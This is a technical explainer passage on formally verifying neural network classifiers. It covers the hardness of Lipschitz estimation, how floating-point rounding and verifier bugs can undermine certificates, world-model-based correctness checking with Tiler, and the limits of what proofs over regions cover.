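To see why, take a network for which it is hard to tell whether the output is ever positive, and pass the output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the function rises somewhere and the constant is above 0. Even an estimate correct only to within a factor of a million would distinguish these cases. Any fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must therefore be extremely loose on some networks, unless all NP problems have fast solutions.

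The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for some restricted networks. If every weight after the first layer is nonnegative, the output is a convex function of the inputs. Froese and colleagues show that computing the constant in the maximum norm then takes 2^d linear programs for d inputs, which is at most eight for up to three inputs. However, a margin is a difference between scores, so it may not be convex even when each score is.

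### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random errors in the weights do not generally make exact checking easy. When every weight and bias has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), no exact method can have a polynomial average running time for every starting network, unless randomised programs can solve all NP problems quickly.

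His proof encodes a 3-SAT puzzle with m conditions in a network with one hidden layer, using four ReLUs per condition. In the puzzles it uses, either some assignment satisfies every condition or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied, so the maximum output lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold. The noise's total effect also grows with m, but at this noise level it almost always stays smaller than this distance. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for the smallest puzzles in the proof, which have 64 conditions.

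The number of inputs grows with the puzzle, so the result does not apply to regions with one to three free inputs. With one hidden layer and three inputs, exact checking is easy with or without noise. Soltanalian does this for networks with 32 ReLUs on a cube. The maximum must lie where three planes meet, either planes on which the ReLUs switch or faces of the cube. There are 32 switching planes and six faces, so he tries all 8,436 combinations of three.

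It is still unknown whether noise would make deep networks with one input easy. The digit construction is probably fragile, because the last of k digits depends on tiny differences in the input, and errors in the early layers could easily be larger than those differences. Hanin and Rolnick's experiment also suggests fragility, since noise removed most of the teeth of a sawtooth network, but their noise was about 200 times as large as Soltanalian's.

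## What a complete certificate does not cover

If a verifier has proved every cell, either with range checks or by listing linear pieces, and has made no mistakes, the region label holds for the network as a mathematical function of real numbers. The program running on a device computes a slightly different function, which the certificate does not cover. The label can also be wrong, even if the program gives it to every input in the region.

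### How rounding changes a label

A deployed network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. It rounds after nearly every operation, and each rounding normally changes the result by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 0.00000006 of its size. If E is the largest error that all this rounding can cause in the margin over a cell, then

deployed margin ≥ real margin − E.

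The label survives rounding wherever the real margin is greater than E. Where the real margin is smaller, rounding may change the label.

E can be large even when the scores are small, because it depends on the size of the numbers inside the network. Suppose the score of class 1 is (16,777,216 + x) − 16,777,216 and the score of class 2 is 0.5. At x = 1 the real margin of class 1 is 0.5. In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. The sum 16,777,217 lies halfway between them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. The computed score of class 1 is then 0, so the program returns class 2. If the program did the subtraction before adding x, it would return class 1.

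Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute labels that a verifier had reported as proved. Each region contained every image whose pixel values all differed from those of a given image by at most a small amount. They darkened the given image until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove the label. They took the input in the region with the lowest margin and randomly changed its pixel values by up to 0.0000002, without leaving the region. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the same kind of network and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, which used a fast method called Winograd convolution, accounted for 32 of the 82.

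These regions were chosen to have margins close to zero. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked at more ordinary cases, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues (2025) that proves a label around an image from the margin at the centre and a Lipschitz constant. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes with exact fractions. Murray still found counterexamples on all three image classifiers he tried, but only in regions with a radius of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he searched the 8-bit images around every certified test image and found no counterexamples.

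The results were worse when Murray tampered with the weights. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 4,000,000, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern for ordinary trained networks where the proof barely succeeds, but even a large margin is not reassuring if someone may have designed the network to deceive the verifier.

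*No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that detect how a program adds numbers and change their behaviour accordingly. On a graphics processor, one of them classified 98.11% of digits correctly when it processed images in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Another reacts to the precision of the arithmetic, and all ten verifier configurations in the study failed to detect it.

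### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Verifiers usually guard against their own rounding errors with outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then remain valid for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic with outward rounding also covers the deployed program if the verifier and the program use the same precision and add in the same order.

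The verifier's interval may not contain the program's result if the program adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the verifier adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again. Every step is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, so its interval contains only 512. A program that starts with 16,777,216 loses each 1 to rounding, so it ends with 0 after the subtraction. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next.

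Another precaution is to accept a cell only if the bound on its margin exceeds some positive threshold. Jia and Rinard warn against simply picking a small number, because a network can multiply its scores, and the errors in them, by any factor. Murray calculates a valid threshold from the weights instead. If the deployed program computes a margin m at the centre of a region of radius r, the label holds for every input that the program can receive in the region if

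m > Lr + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the centre, and E₂ bounds it throughout the region. Both errors count because L limits only how fast the real margin changes. Rounding can make the computed margin jump between two inputs however close together they are. Murray's error bounds hold for any order of addition within a weighted sum, so the program's order doesn't matter, but its precision does.

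This table lists the share of test images that Murray's method certified. In the last column, he replaced some worst-case estimates with measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network.

| Classifier | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for it | Allowing for it, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
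| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The allowance has the largest effect on CIFAR-10 because the error bounds grow with the size of the whole input, while Lr grows only with the radius. Subdividing into smaller cells reduces Lr but barely affects E₁ and E₂, so a cell with a margin below E₁ + E₂ at its centre stays undecided at any depth. This is true even when few inputs are free, because the network still adds up all the fixed ones.

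A third approach is to prove the label directly for the program's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. Such tools can catch, for example, a rounding error in SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. With 15 minutes of processor time for each piece of code, the tools on average gave a correct verdict on only 11% and a wrong one on 3%. They are far too slow for a proof with thousands of cells.

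Jia and Rinard also suggest avoiding the problem by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, the program can round away any error, so it and the verifier compute exactly the same scores.

### Testing every possible input

With one free input, it may be possible to test every possible value instead of relying on a proof. The argument that no finite set of points is enough applies to real numbers, but a 32-bit input has only 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion. Sharp and Jacobson's sampling grid ran a small network about 27 million times per second. The table shows how long a complete test would take at that rate.

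| Free inputs | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8-bit inputs | 16.8 million | 0.6 seconds |
| One 32-bit input, or two 16-bit inputs | 4.3 billion | under 3 minutes |
| Three 16-bit inputs | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4 months |
| Two 32-bit inputs | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 21,000 years |

Limiting the input range also makes exhaustive testing more practical. Only about 8.4 million 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, so testing every pair of values for two inputs in that range would take about a month. For sensors with coarse readings, a complete test is often easier than a proof, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

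Manino and colleagues found the right answers for part of their benchmark by checking 115 properties of mathematical and activation functions at every 32-bit input. Twenty-nine of the properties failed.

A complete test covers the program as it ran during the test. The results may not carry over to another batch size if the order of addition changes with the batch size, as it did for the digit classifier whose accuracy fell to 0.11%.

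### Errors in the verifier

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the verifier. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that two verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that exploits numerical errors in the optimisation software inside some verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated that attack, which fooled three of the eight verifier configurations that could run it.

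A soundness benchmark tests for such errors using problems with known answers. Manino and colleagues generated 48 networks from logical formulas, each built around a chosen solution. That solution gives a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof must be wrong. Another 48 networks encode contradictions and have no counterexample. Across the whole benchmark, about one in five of the software verifiers' verdicts was wrong. That rate does not apply to specialised neural network verifiers, which use different methods.

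Benchmarks can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out, so some researchers prove the verifier itself correct. The proof for VERAPAK covers only the way it cuts cells. Tobler and colleagues' proof covers their whole certifier, but the certifier uses exact fractions, which are slow, and takes tens of hours to prepare the CIFAR-10 network. Murray reduced this to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

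Checking each result is often easier than verifying a large program. According to Davis and colleagues, Desmartin and colleagues (2025) built a verified checker for the proofs that the Marabou verifier produces. If a bug in Marabou produced a faulty proof, the checker would reject it.

Subdivision suits independent checking because the final list of cells can serve as the proof. A short separate program could confirm that the cells fill the region and recalculate the bound on each one, without repeating the failed checks or the search for good cuts. It would catch a missing cell or a wrong bound, but not a mistake it shares with the original verifier, such as loading the wrong weights.

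### When the whole region has the wrong label

The "strong right" area on MathWorks' collision-avoidance map shows the difference between a consistent label and a correct one. The program labels each box with the network's own output at the box's centre, so it proves labels in this suspicious area the same way it does elsewhere. MathWorks recommends further analysis or retraining for the area. It also ran the network at ten points, and the labels matched the map, but this only checks the map against the same network.

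The map's left-right symmetry is some evidence that the network's advice is correct. Reflecting both aircraft from right to left should turn "strong right" into "strong left", and on this map it does. But a network can give bad advice on both sides and still be symmetrical.

Proving that a network is correct requires a source of right answers that is independent of the network. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) get these answers from a model of the world. The model consists of a state space, which contains every relevant situation, and an observation process, which determines what inputs the network can receive in each one. The right answer is a property of the situation, so it is known even for an image that nobody has labelled.

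The program Tiler divides the state space into tiles and finds the right answers for each tile. It then calculates a box containing every input that the tile can produce, and bounds the network's scores over that box. For a classifier, a tile passes if all its states have the same correct class and the lowest possible score of that class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. A pass proves a region label whose class comes from the world model. A tile whose states have different correct classes never passes, so some tiles along the true boundary remain undecided even if the network is perfect.

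Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and angle from a picture of a road. Tiler bounds the error in each estimate. Using 960,000 tiles, it took about 15 hours on 40 processors to prove that the offset estimate is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres. Across 99% of the state space, the limit was 2.65 units. Sampling found an error of 9.12 units, so much of the worst-case limit reflects a real fault in the network. A stability proof could have succeeded around the image that produced this error, because the network could give nearly the same wrong estimate for every nearby image.

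The guarantee depends on the world model. Yang and Rinard's model of a road has a centreline, two side lines and a black sky, but no shadows or other cars. They expect the approach to work when a few numbers describe the situation and the observation process can be modelled precisely, but photographs of cats, for example, meet neither condition.

### Inputs beside and beyond the region

A proof over a line or surface does not cover the inputs beside it. For example, a network with inputs x and y can have the margin 1 − 1000|y|, since two ReLUs are enough to compute |y|. If y is fixed at 0, the margin is 1 for every x, and a range check can prove the label along the whole line. At y = 0.002 the margin is −1 for every x, so every point on that parallel line has a different label from the points at y = 0.

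A surface stretched between images with two free inputs has zero volume in a space of 3,072 colour values, so a proof for the whole surface covers a zero share of the possible images. The proof may not even cover saved copies of the images on the surface. A blend of two photographs usually has fractional colour values, and saving it as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds each value by up to half a level, which usually moves the image off the surface.

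A proof can also cover inputs near the surface. If the margin is at least m on the surface and has Lipschitz constant L over the whole input space, the label also holds for every input less than m/L from the surface. In the example with |y|, that distance is 0.001. Another way is to verify the label on boxes that enclose the surface. Tiler builds these boxes by finding the range of each pixel's value over a tile. The boxes include many images that the camera could never take, which loosens the bounds. They also have zero width in the dimension of any pixel that never changes. The upper half of every road image is black sky, so an image with one slightly brighter pixel there lies outside every box.

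Fixing inputs to single values has the same effect. MathWorks' map applies only when the distance is exactly 15,000 feet and both speeds have their chosen values, so it proves nothing at 15,001 feet. The system also uses different networks depending on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the map covers only one of these networks.

A network also returns a label for inputs outside the tested ranges, with no warning. A separate program can compare each new input with the limits of the proved cells and reject any input outside them. Yang and Rinard consider a similar check for their boxes. They know of no practical way to tell whether an image could have come from the modelled road, but they can easily test whether it lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output is within the range proved for that box, even if no camera position could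 produce the image.
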